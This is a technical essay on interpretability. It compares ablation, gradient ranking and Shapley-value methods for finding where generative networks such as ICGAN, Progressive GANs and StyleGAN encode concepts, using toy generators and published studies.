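Suppose a generator has three layers, and each layer contributes a signal to the digit. The signals $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are all 1 in the intact generator, and suppressing a layer sets its signal to 0. The digit's visibility $v$ runs from 0, when it is absent, to 1, when it is intact. Three simple ways of combining the signals are

$$v_{\text{redundant}} = \min(1,\, c_1+c_2+c_3), \qquad v_{\text{product}} = c_1c_2c_3, \qquad v_{\text{average}} = \frac{c_1+c_2+c_3}{3}.$$

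In the redundant generator, any one layer is enough to draw the whole digit. In the product generator, every layer is necessary. In the average generator, each layer supplies a third of the digit.

In a fourth generator, which I will call the fading generator, no layer has a special connection with the digit. Suppressing channels in any layer gives the later layers inputs unlike those in training, which weakens every signal in the image, including the background, to 0.7 of its previous strength. Suppressing channels in five layers therefore leaves the digit's visibility at $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$.

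| Generator | Intact | One layer suppressed | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Fading | 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

If a viewer needs a visibility of at least 0.4 to recognise the digit, the digit survives any single suppression in the redundant, average and fading generators, and disappears after two or three. The product generator seems to contradict the published result only because the table assumes that suppression removes a layer's whole signal. If suppressing the top tenth of the channels weakens the signal to 0.7 instead of removing it, the product generator gives visibilities of 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34 after one, two and three suppressions, the same as the fading generator. All four generators are then compatible with the published result that the digit survives suppression of any single layer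 but disappears when several are suppressed.

Real networks contain similar arrangements. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections inside a language model into OR, AND and ADDER gates, which correspond to the redundant, product and average generators. On GPT-2's name task, removing one connection into an AND gate changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The connections into an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, while those into an AND gate typically came from components with different functions.

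Whole layers can differ in the same way. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, a 2016 paper on image classifiers, compares VGG, a plain chain of layers, with a network of 54 residual blocks, each with a connection that bypasses it. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, as in the product generator. Deleting one residual block usually had very little effect. The redundant generator would behave this way, but so would an average generator with 54 layers, each supplying less than 2% of the result, so deleting one block at a time can't distinguish the two.

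### The order of removal

In the redundant generator, the digit disappears only once a researcher has suppressed all three layers. It disappears at layer 3 if they work from front to back, at layer 1 if they work from back to front, and at layer 2 if they leave the middle layer until last. Accumulative ablation would therefore place the digit in a different layer each time, although the three layers are identical.

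The average generator can be more misleading. With the same threshold of 0.4, the digit disappears at the second suppression. If layer 2 is suppressed first and layer 1 second, the digit disappears at layer 1. But front-to-back and back-to-front ablation both suppress layer 2 second, so their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that layer 2 holds the digit.

If only one layer holds a concept, the concept disappears when that layer is suppressed, regardless of the order in which layers are suppressed. Wang and colleagues report only one order, starting from the front of the generator, so the layer at which their digit finally disappeared is not evidence of where the generator encodes it. This is less of a problem for their background colour result, because the colour also changed when they suppressed a late layer alone. That would not happen if the earlier layers held complete copies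 of the colour information that could replace what was suppressed.

Automated searches for the important parts of a language model have the same difficulty. Some test connections one at a time and discard any whose removal makes little difference. At an OR gate, such a search discards all but one connection, and the search order determines which one it keeps. Chen and colleagues ran searches with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between each pair of results. They repeated this with a version that also finds complete OR gates. On the name task, with results of 1,000 connections, one widely used search differed between seeds by about 22 more connections than the improved version did.

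### The argument for distributed encoding

Written out in full, the inference from Wang and colleagues' two results to distributed encoding has four premises:

1. Suppressing the top tenth of the channels in any single layer leaves the digit recognisable.
2. Suppressing the top tenths of several layers together removes it.
3. The top tenth of each layer contains the channels that matter for the digit.
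4. The loss is specific to the digit and not part of general damage to the image.

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that no single layer alone accounts for the digit. If the top tenth of each layer in the redundant generator carries that layer's whole signal, and suppressing that tenth affects nothing else, then all four premises hold even though each layer can draw the digit by itself. The argument also needs the premise that no layer would be enough on its own, which neither kind of ablation tests.

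The first premise is the best supported, since Wang and colleagues observed it. But it covers the removal of only a tenth of a layer, which is not enough to support a conclusion about the whole layer. If the other nine tenths are enough to draw the digit, one layer could hold all the information about it, spread over many channels.

### How the latent code re-enters

The digit could also survive because the generator receives the latent code again after the suppressed channels. The connection from the latent code turns each channel $x_i$ into

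$$y_i = \alpha_i(z)\,x_i + \beta_i(z),$$

and the paper leaves open whether suppression comes before or after this step. What follows is a derivation from the formula and not something Wang and colleagues report.

Suppressing the channel before the step sets $x_i = 0$, so $y_i = \beta_i(z)$. The channel then has the same value at every position, but that value still depends on the code. Suppose $x_i = 3$ at some point on the stroke of a 7, with $\alpha_i = 2$ and $\beta_i = 1.5$. The next layer normally receives 7.5, and after suppression it receives 1.5. If the code for a 3 gives $\beta_i = -1.5$, the next layer receives −1.5 instead, so the suppressed channel still carries information that distinguishes a 7 from a 3.

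Suppressing the channel after the step sets $y_i = 0$, which removes all information about the code from that channel. But the next connection adds its own shift, $\beta'_j(z)$, to every channel $j$ that it receives, so information about the code returns one step later unless the suppressed layer is the last.

A value that is the same everywhere can set the colour of a flat background. It can't show where the stroke of a 7 should go, but it can determine which patterns from the surviving channels the later layers use. Suppose a later channel computes $\text{ReLU}(p + y_i)$, where $p$ is a surviving pattern with values between −1 and 1. With $y_i = 1.5$, the sum is always positive, so the pattern passes through. With $y_i = -1.5$, the sum is always negative, so ReLU replaces the whole pattern with zero. A suppressed channel could therefore still switch on a stroke of a 7 and switch off a stroke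 of a 3. When 90% of the layer's channels survive, many usable patterns may remain.

Each later layer therefore gets information about which digit to draw from both the layer before it and the code itself. This resembles the redundant generator, and it comes from the architecture, so we would expect any generator of this design that uses the connection to the code to show some resistance to single-layer suppression, even if training had not divided the information about the digit among the layers.

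A researcher could test this by suppressing a layer and replacing the scales and shifts in all later connections with their averages over many codes. If the digit then disappears, the code re-entering through those connections may have been preserving it. But the averages alone could damage the digit, so the researcher would also need to test them without suppressing any layer.

The position of the connection also affects the ranking. By the chain rule,

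$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \alpha_i(z)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}.$$

A channel with $\alpha_i = 3$ scores three times as high before the connection as after it, while a channel with $\alpha_i = 0.5$ scores half as high, so the top tenth could contain different channels depending on where the researcher measures the gradients.

### Damage that builds up across layers

The second premise is that suppressing several layers removes the digit. Even if it always does, the combined effect could come from interactions between the layers rather than from what each one holds. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, a 2026 study of removing layers to speed up language models, explains that the effects of several removals do not generally add up, because removing one layer changes the activations that later layers receive.

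Molchanov and colleagues saw damage build up this way in VGG-16. They measured once how removing each channel on its own changed the loss, then removed channels one by one without retraining the network or updating the measurements. Some channels looked harmful because removing them reduced the loss. But starting with the channels whose removal reduced the loss most gave lower accuracy than starting with those whose removal changed it least in either direction. Molchanov and colleagues conclude that large changes accumulate into instability, even when each seems beneficial by itself.

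The most complete measurements come from language models. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divided four models into groups of one or two layers and removed every possible set of groups up to a fixed size, testing about 53,000 pruned models in all. In the smallest model, the loss from removing groups together differed from the sum of the losses from removing each group alone. The difference was 21% of the combined loss for two groups and 50% for six.

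Leaving aside a few critical groups of layers, mostly at the start of each model, removing two nearby groups did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This extra damage faded with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. When Su and colleagues removed four or more groups, the least damaging choice always left gaps between some of them. Removing the best unbroken block instead gave a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, that was 18% to 588% higher.

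Accumulative ablation from the front of a generator always suppresses an unbroken block of layers. If image generators behave like these language models, damage is most likely to compound in that arrangement. Whether they do is unknown, because Su and colleagues removed whole layers and measured general performance, whereas Wang and colleagues suppressed a tenth of each layer and looked at one concept. The extra damage remained when Su and colleagues replaced each removed layer with its average contribution, so an unsuitable replacement value doesn't explain it. Su and colleagues attribute it to losing the computation that the layers perform.

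### Whether the ranking finds the right channels

The third premise is doubtful partly because the gradient score can predict the effect of suppression poorly. It also fails for a more basic reason in the redundant generator, where the signals sum to 3 and the visibility stays at 1 as long as the sum is at least 1. A tiny change in any signal therefore has no effect, and every channel that carries only this signal has a gradient of zero. The top tenth would have to consist of other channels, and suppressing them would leave the digit unchanged, even in all three layers.

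Chen and colleagues draw the same conclusion about gradient estimates in language models. Estimates that start from the intact model can recover AND and ADDER gates but miss every connection of an OR gate. A layer's score can therefore be least informative when other layers hold the same information.

Gong and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 backup units, which became active only after the main units were removed, and 100 inert units. A gradient score from the intact system ranked a random backup unit above a random inert one 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When they measured the gradient after removing the main units, this rose to 85%.

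### Whether the loss is specific to the digit

The background provides some evidence for the fourth premise. In the fading generator, the background would weaken along with the digit, and after five layers both would be at 0.168 of their original strength. ICGAN's background colour survived suppression in five layers, so if the digit had disappeared by then, ICGAN was not simply a fading generator.

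A milder version of the same explanation remains possible, in which suppression damages every shape in the image and the later connections restore the flat colour through $\beta(z)$. An image from ICGAN contains only one shape, so losing the 7 looks the same as losing the ability to draw any strokes. Training the generator on images with a second object, such as a small square beside the digit, would separate these possibilities. If the network used the suppressed channels specifically for the digit, the square should survive.

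### Tests that separate the explanations

The simplest test is to raise the fraction of suppressed channels in one layer from 10% to 100%. If the digit disappears at 30%, the original fraction was too small, and that layer may have contained the digit information. If the digit still appears at 100%, the information must reach the image by another route, such as the latent code or a residual connection. In a plain chain of layers, suppressing a whole layer removes all differences between images, so only intermediate fractions are informative.

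A researcher should repeat each step with random channels from the same layer as a control. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives an example using Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Replacing the output of each of the 20 top-ranked filters with its mean cut accuracy from 74% to 8%, while doing the same to 20 random filters did not change it. *Refit the Probe*, a 2026 study of language models, applies a similar control layer by layer. It counts an effect as specific only if removing the selected directions does at least three times as much damage as removing random ones from the same layer.

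Matching only the number of channels may not be enough, because random channels often do very little. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control when they looked for the backups of three attention heads in GPT-2. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the original set in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the original result depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much the removal disturbed the model. For the digit generator, removing a suitable random set would change the image by the same total amount as removing the top tenth. If it also destroyed the digit equally often, the original loss would look like general damage.

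Rescoring after each step addresses the problem with gradients in redundant generators. After suppressing one layer, the researcher would regenerate the image, compute new gradients, and use them to choose channels in the next layer. Channels that were unimportant while another layer held a copy of the same information may now score high. In GPT-2, Gong and colleagues found that the gradient after removal ranked a random backup head above a random non-backup head 77% of the time. Comparing a corrected gradient score before and after removal matched the 94% they reached with measured effects. For a generator, the change in a channel's score could therefore be more useful than the new score alone.

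Ablating pairs of layers shows how their effects combine. If $d_i$ is the loss of visibility from suppressing layer $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the loss from suppressing layers $i$ and $j$ together, their interaction is $d_{ij} - d_i - d_j$. Su and colleagues use a general version for any set of layers $S$,

$$\mu(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|R|}\, d(R),$$

where $R$ runs over all the sets inside $S$, and $d(R)$ is the loss from suppressing the layers in $R$. The result is the part of the loss that no smaller set accounts for. For the toy generators, it gives the following values.

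| Generator | One layer | Pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Fading | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.027 |

Ablating layers only in pairs would miss the redundancy, because the third layer still draws the whole digit. If $n$ layers each hold a complete copy, ablating fewer than $n$ layers cannot reveal the copies. Gong and colleagues found a comparable case in GPT-2's name task. Removing only the eight backup heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.30, about as little as removing only the three main heads. Removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the two separate effects (0.67). With a random set of heads of the same size, the separate effects roughly added up.

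A combined effect smaller than the sum is harder to interpret, because it can occur with or without redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, a 2026 study of a model trained on gene activity, reports that removing two related features together had 0.74 times the effect expected from their separate removals, and removing three had 0.59 times. The study treats this as redundancy. In the product generator, the corresponding figures are even lower, 0.50 and 0.33, although no layer can replace another. The first removal destroys the digit, so the others have nothing left to remove. The size of the individual effects helps distinguish redundancy from this kind of failure, because removing one of several complete copies should do almost nothing.

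It would also be easy to reverse the order of accumulative ablation and check whether the digit disappears at the same layer either way. The average generator shows why two orders may not be enough, so adding some random orders would be better.

A further test starts with every layer suppressed and restores one at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a 2024 guide, explains the logic with two-input gates. Removing either input of an OR gate has no effect, but restoring either one to a disrupted network brings back the output. The reverse is true for an AND gate. In the toy generators, restoring one layer raises visibility by 1 in the redundant generator, 0 in the product generator, 0.33 in the average generator and 0.15 in the fading generator. This directly tests the missing fifth premise, because a layer that restores the whole digit is enough on its own. In ICGAN, the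 test would have to block the code from re-entering, because the digit might otherwise return through that connection rather than the restored layer.

### Averaging over every order

Since the effect of a layer can depend on which others are intact, one solution is to average over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among the players. For a generator with $n$ layers, the value for layer $i$ is

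$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[V\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - V\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big].$$

Here $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders of adding the layers, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of layers before $i$ in that order. $V(S)$ is the visibility of the digit when only the layers in $S$ are intact. For each order, we start with every layer suppressed, restore them one at a time, and record how much more visible the digit becomes when layer $i$ is restored.

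The layers' values add up to the difference between the intact generator and the fully suppressed one. Two layers that have the same effect in every combination receive the same value, and a layer that never has an effect receives zero.

Three layers can be ordered in six ways. Layer 1 comes first in two of them, second in two and third in two. The table shows how much layer 1 adds in each position.

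| Position of layer 1 | Redundant | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each layer therefore receives one third in all three generators. The Shapley value is the same whether any layer is enough on its own, as in the redundant generator, or no layer has any effect without the others, as in the product generator. The layers of the fading generator also have equal values, 0.22 each, although none of them encodes the digit. Equal values show only that the layers are interchangeable in their effects. The rows of the table are more informative than their average because they show when a layer's contribution depends on the others.

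Shapley values are more useful for finding important components. Ghorbani and Zou used them to find the filters that Inception-v3 needs to recognise a particular class, such as zebras, and compared the ranking with one based on removing each filter alone. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced the network's ability to recognise the class more than removing the top filters from the other ranking. Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical because the number of combinations doubles with every added component, so they estimated the values from random orders.

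### An index of distributed computation

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, use Shapley values to measure how widely a network distributes its work. If $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of unit $i$ and the network has $N$ units, their index is

$$D = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\phi_i^2}{\sum_j \phi_j^2}.$$

The sum is the entropy of the shares $p_i$. Dividing it by $\log N$ makes the index range from 0, when only one unit contributes, to 1, when all units contribute equally. Squaring the values prevents negative contributions from cancelling positive ones, but also gives large contributions more weight. For three layers with values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the index is 0.14, compared with 0.58 without squaring.

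Dixit and colleagues applied the index to small classifiers of handwritten digits. They trained some with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and others without it, then estimated how much each neuron in the hidden layer contributed to accuracy. The index was higher without regularisation, whatever the number of neurons. It was also higher for the digit 9 than for the digit 1, which suggests that recognising a more complex shape involves more neurons.

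They then removed neurons from networks with 200 hidden neurons. Removing the 40 that contributed most reduced the accuracy of the regularised networks to chance, while the unregularised networks still reached about 50%. Removing the 160 that contributed least had no effect on the regularised networks and slightly reduced the accuracy of the unregularised ones. These results support the claim that unregularised networks spread the task across more neurons, and they are stronger evidence than the index because they test many neurons together.

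The index alone isn't enough to identify what kind of distribution a network has. The redundant, product, average and fading generators all have an index of 1, the highest possible value, because their layers have equal Shapley values. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions aren't enough to determine whether two neurons have overlapping functions. They suggest analysing pairs of neurons instead, but leave this to later work.

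For ICGAN, a researcher could test every combination of intact and suppressed layers instead of relying on averages or estimates. Wang and colleagues' description implies seven layers, so there are only $2^7 = 128$ combinations. With 1,000 images for each, the experiment would need 128,000 small images, which their existing classifier could label. The results would cover every order of removal, every pair of layers and every case in which only one layer is intact. Repeating the experiment with matched random channels would show how much of the loss is specific to the ranking.

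## Which layers hold which concepts in other GANs?

Wang and colleagues contrast their digit generator with the generators in *GAN Dissection*, where suppression in a single layer could remove an object. Bau and colleagues ran those experiments in 2018 on Progressive GANs, which generate scenes such as bedrooms, churches and conference rooms. A Progressive GAN receives the latent code only at its first layer, and each later layer receives only the previous layer's output. If latent injection explains the contrast, suppression in one layer of a Progressive GAN should easily remove objects.

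### Matching channels to objects

Bau and colleagues first looked for channels whose activity coincides with an object. They enlarged a channel's grid to the size of the image and marked every position where the activation exceeded a threshold. They then compared the marked area with the area that a segmentation network labelled as, for example, a tree. Their measure is the intersection over union (IoU),

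$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u(z) \cap S_c(z)|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u(z) \cup S_c(z)|},$$

where $A_u(z)$ is the area that channel $u$ marks in the image from latent code $z$, $S_c(z)$ is the area of object $c$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over many codes. If a channel marks 40 pixels, the tree covers 50 and the two areas share 30, the union is 60 pixels and the IoU is 0.5.

Most matches between channels and objects are loose. Bau and colleagues counted a match if the IoU was at least 0.05 and the channel classified more than 75% of pixels correctly. One of their best examples, a channel that matched dining tables of many shapes and colours, had an IoU of 0.34. Many channels can also match the same object. In the fourth layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 channels matched sofas.

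In a comparison with human judgement in the same layer, people agreed on a name for 201 channels. The method labelled 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. The method can't label anything outside the segmentation network's vocabulary, so a channel that reliably drew white bars above and below the picture received no label.

In a generator with 14 convolutional layers, almost no channel in the first layer matched an object. Objects and their parts appeared in layers 4 to 7, while channels from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. When each layer receives input only from the one before it, the first layer must already contain the information that there will be a sofa, so this result shows where single channels start to match the sofa's outline.

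The first layers may also do badly because of the measure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that made the digit generator, found in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* that overlap matching often fails for small regions and for layers with small grids. On a 4 by 4 grid, each position covers a sixteenth of the image, so a channel could be essential for a lamp and still have a very low IoU with it.

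### Finding the channels that cause an object

A channel can follow trees without helping to draw them. Bau and colleagues therefore intervened in two directions, ablating channels or inserting them, which means setting them to their typical value where the object is present. They define the average causal effect of a set of channels $U$ on an object $c$ as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)].$$

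Here $x_i$ is the image after insertion at positions $P$, $x_a$ is the image after ablation there, and $s_c$ indicates whether the segmentation network finds the object. If 60% of the tested positions show a tree after insertion and 10% do after ablation, the effect is 0.5. Bau and colleagues also divide this effect by how common the object normally is, so that effects can be compared between rare and common objects.

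There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 channels from 512, so they could not test every set. Their search over partial interventions finds

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \left(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\right),$$

where $\alpha$ holds a degree of intervention $\alpha_u$ for each channel and $\lambda$ weights the penalty on large values. Partial ablation multiplies a channel by $1 - \alpha_u$, and partial insertion moves it the same fraction of the way to its typical value. The search starts from the IoU scores, and the 20 channels with the largest final values form the causal set. The same set then applies to every image, unlike a ranking from equation 7.

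### Objects that resist removal

Bau and colleagues removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms by suppressing 20 of 512 channels, with a different set for each type of object. Suppressing the sets for tables and chairs only made these objects smaller or sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes similar objects such as paintings took their place.

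Concepts can therefore resist removal from a single layer even without latent injection. This undermines the contrast that Wang and colleagues draw, because their digit might also survive in a plain chain.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly all the training images of a scene contain it, as with chairs in conference rooms and windows in bedrooms. They did not test this explanation, and tables may instead be hard to remove because they depend on more than 20 channels. If the explanation is right, it applies even more strongly to the digit generator, since every image in its training set contained a digit.

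Wang and colleagues' dataset could be used to test why the digit survives suppression. It includes about 10,850 flat-colour training images without a digit, which they used only to train the classifier. Adding these to the generator's training images would allow it to learn to produce images without a digit. If suppression in one layer could then remove the digit, the original training data would explain its survival better than the connection does.

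Whether an inserted object appears depends partly on later layers. Bau and colleagues set 20 door channels in layer 4 to the same high value at different places in church scenes. Doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited the building, but not in the sky or on trees. The change to layer 4 grew as it passed through the later layers, peaked at layer 12, and had a larger final effect near buildings. The door channels in layer 4 are therefore not enough to produce a door without suitable surroundings.

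The same paper includes a random-channel control, which the digit experiment lacks. Bau and colleagues looked through images and, in about ten minutes, found 20 channels in layer 4 that caused visual faults (artifacts). Suppressing them improved the FID (lower is better) from 43.16 to 27.14, while suppressing 20 random channels gave 43.17. People judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random control.

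The choice of channels clearly mattered, although the random channels were a weak control. Bau and colleagues ran the test on images in which the artifact channels were highly active, so suppressing those channels was a large change. They did not select images for high activity in the random channels.

### Gradient maps of style channels

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, combined gradients with segmentation in StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. StyleGAN2 scales each channel by a single number computed from the latent code. Wu and colleagues call these numbers style channels. They calculated a gradient map of how strongly each part of the image responds to a tiny change in one style channel.

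To compare the map with a region such as the hair, they kept only its strongest positions, as many as there are positions in the region. If $G_u$ is the gradient map of style channel $u$, $t$ is the threshold that keeps this number of positions, and $M_c$ is the region, the score is

$$OC_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}.$$

Squaring the size of the region favours small regions, where a large overlap is harder to get by chance. Wu and colleagues found the best region for each style channel in each of 1,000 images. They called a channel locally active if the same region was best in most images and the next most frequent region was best at most half as often.

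This differs from equation 7, which sums a channel's influence on only the marked pixels. Suppose an image has four pixels and the concept covers the first two.

| Style channel | Response of the four pixels | Total response in the region | Strongest two pixels in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 6 | 0 of 2 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 2 of 2 |

A score computed only over the marked region ranks A first, even though A affects the background more. The overlap ranks B first because B's effect is confined to the region, but it does not reflect how tiny that effect is. The gradient map is better for finding channels specific to a place, and the averaged gradient for finding channels with a large influence there.

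Wang, Chen and colleagues developed a score that has some of both advantages. They backpropagated the mask of a region to every style channel, took the absolute value of each gradient, and averaged over 10,000 images. If $g_r$ is a channel's average score for region $r$, they selected channels by the share

$$\frac{g_r}{\sum_c g_c},$$

where the sum covers all regions. In the digit generator, this would mean dividing a channel's score for the digit by the sum of its scores for the digit and the background. A channel that affects both equally would have a share of only a half. Positive and negative effects could still cancel within each region, as in equation 7.

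In the StyleGAN2 model of faces, Wu and colleagues found that 1,871 of 6,048 style channels (31%) were locally active. The shares were lower for cars (15%) and bedrooms (8%). Most of the locally active channels were in the middle layers. A further 3,040 style channels in the face model control how it converts each layer's output into colours. None of these had a local effect, and changing them altered colour but not shape.

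The concentration in the middle layers follows partly from the definition of local activity. An early channel that turns the head also affects the hair, the face and the background, so it isn't specific to one region. Neither is a late channel that warms the colour of the whole photograph. The result shows which layers control local parts of an image, but not which layers control changes that span several regions.

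Wu and colleagues also searched for style channels that control particular attributes by comparing the styles of example images with the average style. They found at least one such channel for 16 of 26 attributes. The channels they list for glasses are in layers with 8 by 8 grids, the one for smiling is in a 16 by 16 layer, those for black, blond and grey hair are in 64 by 64 layers, and the one for lipstick is in a 128 by 128 layer.

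Some attributes had channels at several depths. The eight channels for a fringe, for example, came from layers with grids between 8 by 8 and 32 by 32. Wu and colleagues describe these channels as controls for different hairstyles rather than duplicates, so a broad concept such as "fringe" can be spread over several layers because it covers several narrower concepts.

### Changing the code one layer at a time

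Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, changed the latent code that enters each layer rather than the channels. Their main model was a StyleGAN with 14 convolutional layers, trained on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. They used existing image classifiers to score generated rooms for a concept such as indoor lighting. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the latent codes of high-scoring and low-scoring images. This gave them a direction $n$ to move a code in to add the concept.

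For a concept $i$, they measured

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\Big(F_i\big(G(z^k + \lambda n_i)\big) - F_i\big(G(z^k)\big),\, 0\Big),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $F_i$ is the classifier's score, $\lambda$ is the size of the step and $K$ is the number of images. To test individual layers, they made the same kind of move in the transformed code that enters one layer. Layout responded most at layers 0 and 1, the type of furniture at layers 2 to 5, attributes such as lighting at layers 6 to 11, and the colour scheme at layers 12 and 13.

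Twenty people also chose the layers they thought best for each kind of edit, and their choices largely matched the scores. For layout, 95% chose the first group of layers, while 90% chose the second for objects and 85% the third for attributes. For the colour scheme, 75% chose the last group and 25% the one before it.

This experiment shows only what each layer gets from its own copy of the code. Suppression tests what the layer's activations already carry from earlier layers. For example, a StyleGAN layer could be essential to the picture because it passes on the outline of a bed from earlier layers, even if changing the code at that layer had no effect on the bed.

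Yang and colleagues also discard every negative change before averaging. If a move brightens half the images and darkens the other half equally, the score is positive even though the average change is zero. A layer that disturbs the image at random can therefore get a positive score, and scoring random moves of the same size would show how large it is.

### Repairing images through successive layers

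Two later studies suppressed parts of several layers in sequence to remove artifacts. Their comparisons of single layers with groups of layers are the closest counterpart to Wang and colleagues' layer-wise and accumulative tests.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) labelled 2,000 images from Progressive GANs as normal or defective and trained a classifier on them. They used Grad-CAM to mark the parts of each image that led to a defective classification. They then ranked channels by how much their activity overlapped with the marked parts, using the same kind of IoU as Bau and colleagues.

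Suppressing the top 20 channels of layer 6 removed some artifacts but left others, including faulty textures on churches. Several channels contributed to each kind of artifact, and the top 20 did not include all the channels that caused the faulty textures. Suppressing more channels removed more of an artifact but also degraded the trees and the building.

However, Tousi and colleagues repaired the faulty textures by changing layer 6 alone, where they suppressed 15 texture channels that they had picked by hand. The automatic ranking had failed to find the right channels in that layer, and the same may have happened with ICGAN's digit.

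They weakened the top 20% of channels in each of the first six layers. Each selected activation $h$ becomes $0.9(1 - DS)h$, where $DS$ is the channel's defect score, from 0 to 1. A channel with a score of 0.6 keeps 36% of its activation. The generator computes each layer from the corrected output of the previous one, so a fault can fade gradually without a large change at any one layer.

The table gives the FID for each method. The second row uses Bau and colleagues' automatic method for finding artifact channels. It selects a channel if the images in which that channel is most active have a poor FID.

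| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective images, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Single layer, ranked by FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Single layer, ranked by defect score | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Random channels | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Normal images | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Sequential correction had the best result each time. For churches it came close to the FID of normal images, but for faces it was only slightly better than correcting a single layer. It also weakens channels instead of setting them to zero, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from using several layers and how much from the gentler change. Weakening channels in layer 6 alone would separate the two effects.

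In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) measured how often each activation in StyleGAN2 was positive across 30,000 images. For each defective face, they then set to zero the positive activations that had been positive in at most 30% of those images. This required neither a classifier nor gradients. They reasoned that rare activations produce unusual details, some of which are defective. As a control, they removed a random 30% of the positive activations.

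| Layers suppressed | FID, rare activations | FID, random activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| 0 | 44.9 | 43.5 |
| 1 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| 3 | 31.9 | 55.4 |
| 0 and 1 | 35.6 | 52.4 |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 29.6 | 178.0 |
| 0, 1, 3 and 5 | 39.2 | 226.7 |

The best result came from layers 0, 1 and 3 together, but layer 3 alone produced 17.0 of the 19.3 points of improvement. In layer 0, random suppression worked slightly better than suppressing rare activations, so the improvement there is not evidence that rare activations caused the faults.

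Choi and colleagues show why a fault can appear in many layers at once. In a face with a strange object on its chin, rare activations clustered around the chin in layers 5 and 7. Suppressing rare activations in layers 0, 1 and 3 also removed the cluster from the later layers, so it was there largely because of the earlier ones. Counting every layer where the cluster appeared would have exaggerated how widely the generator encoded the fault.

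The random control matters even more for accumulative ablation. Random suppression in layers 0, 1 and 3 separately changed the FID by −5.4, −4.4 and +6.5 points, but suppressing all three together raised it by 129.1. That is far more than the sum of the separate changes (−3.3), though the sum is only a rough guide because FID doesn't measure damage on an even scale. In this image generator, damage from random suppression compounds across layers, even though the latent code enters at every layer.

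This makes it more plausible that general damage explains any loss of ICGAN's digit under accumulative ablation, although Choi and colleagues removed a larger fraction of channels than the tenth removed in the digit experiment.

### A face generator, filter by filter

Dixit and colleagues applied their Shapley analysis to a face generator with six layers and 1,987 filters, each of which produces one channel. The generator uses Radford and colleagues' simple design, in which the latent code enters only at the first layer. For each filter, Dixit and colleagues estimated a separate Shapley value for every pixel of 32 faces. The resulting images show where the filter adds to or subtracts from each face.

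The paper reports that filters in the first layer contributed to facial features, while later filters contributed to edges and textures. The three filters in the last layer produced red, green and blue. This follows from the design, since the final layer has to output each pixel's three colour values, and it would be true of any generator with such a layer, even one that had learned nothing about faces.

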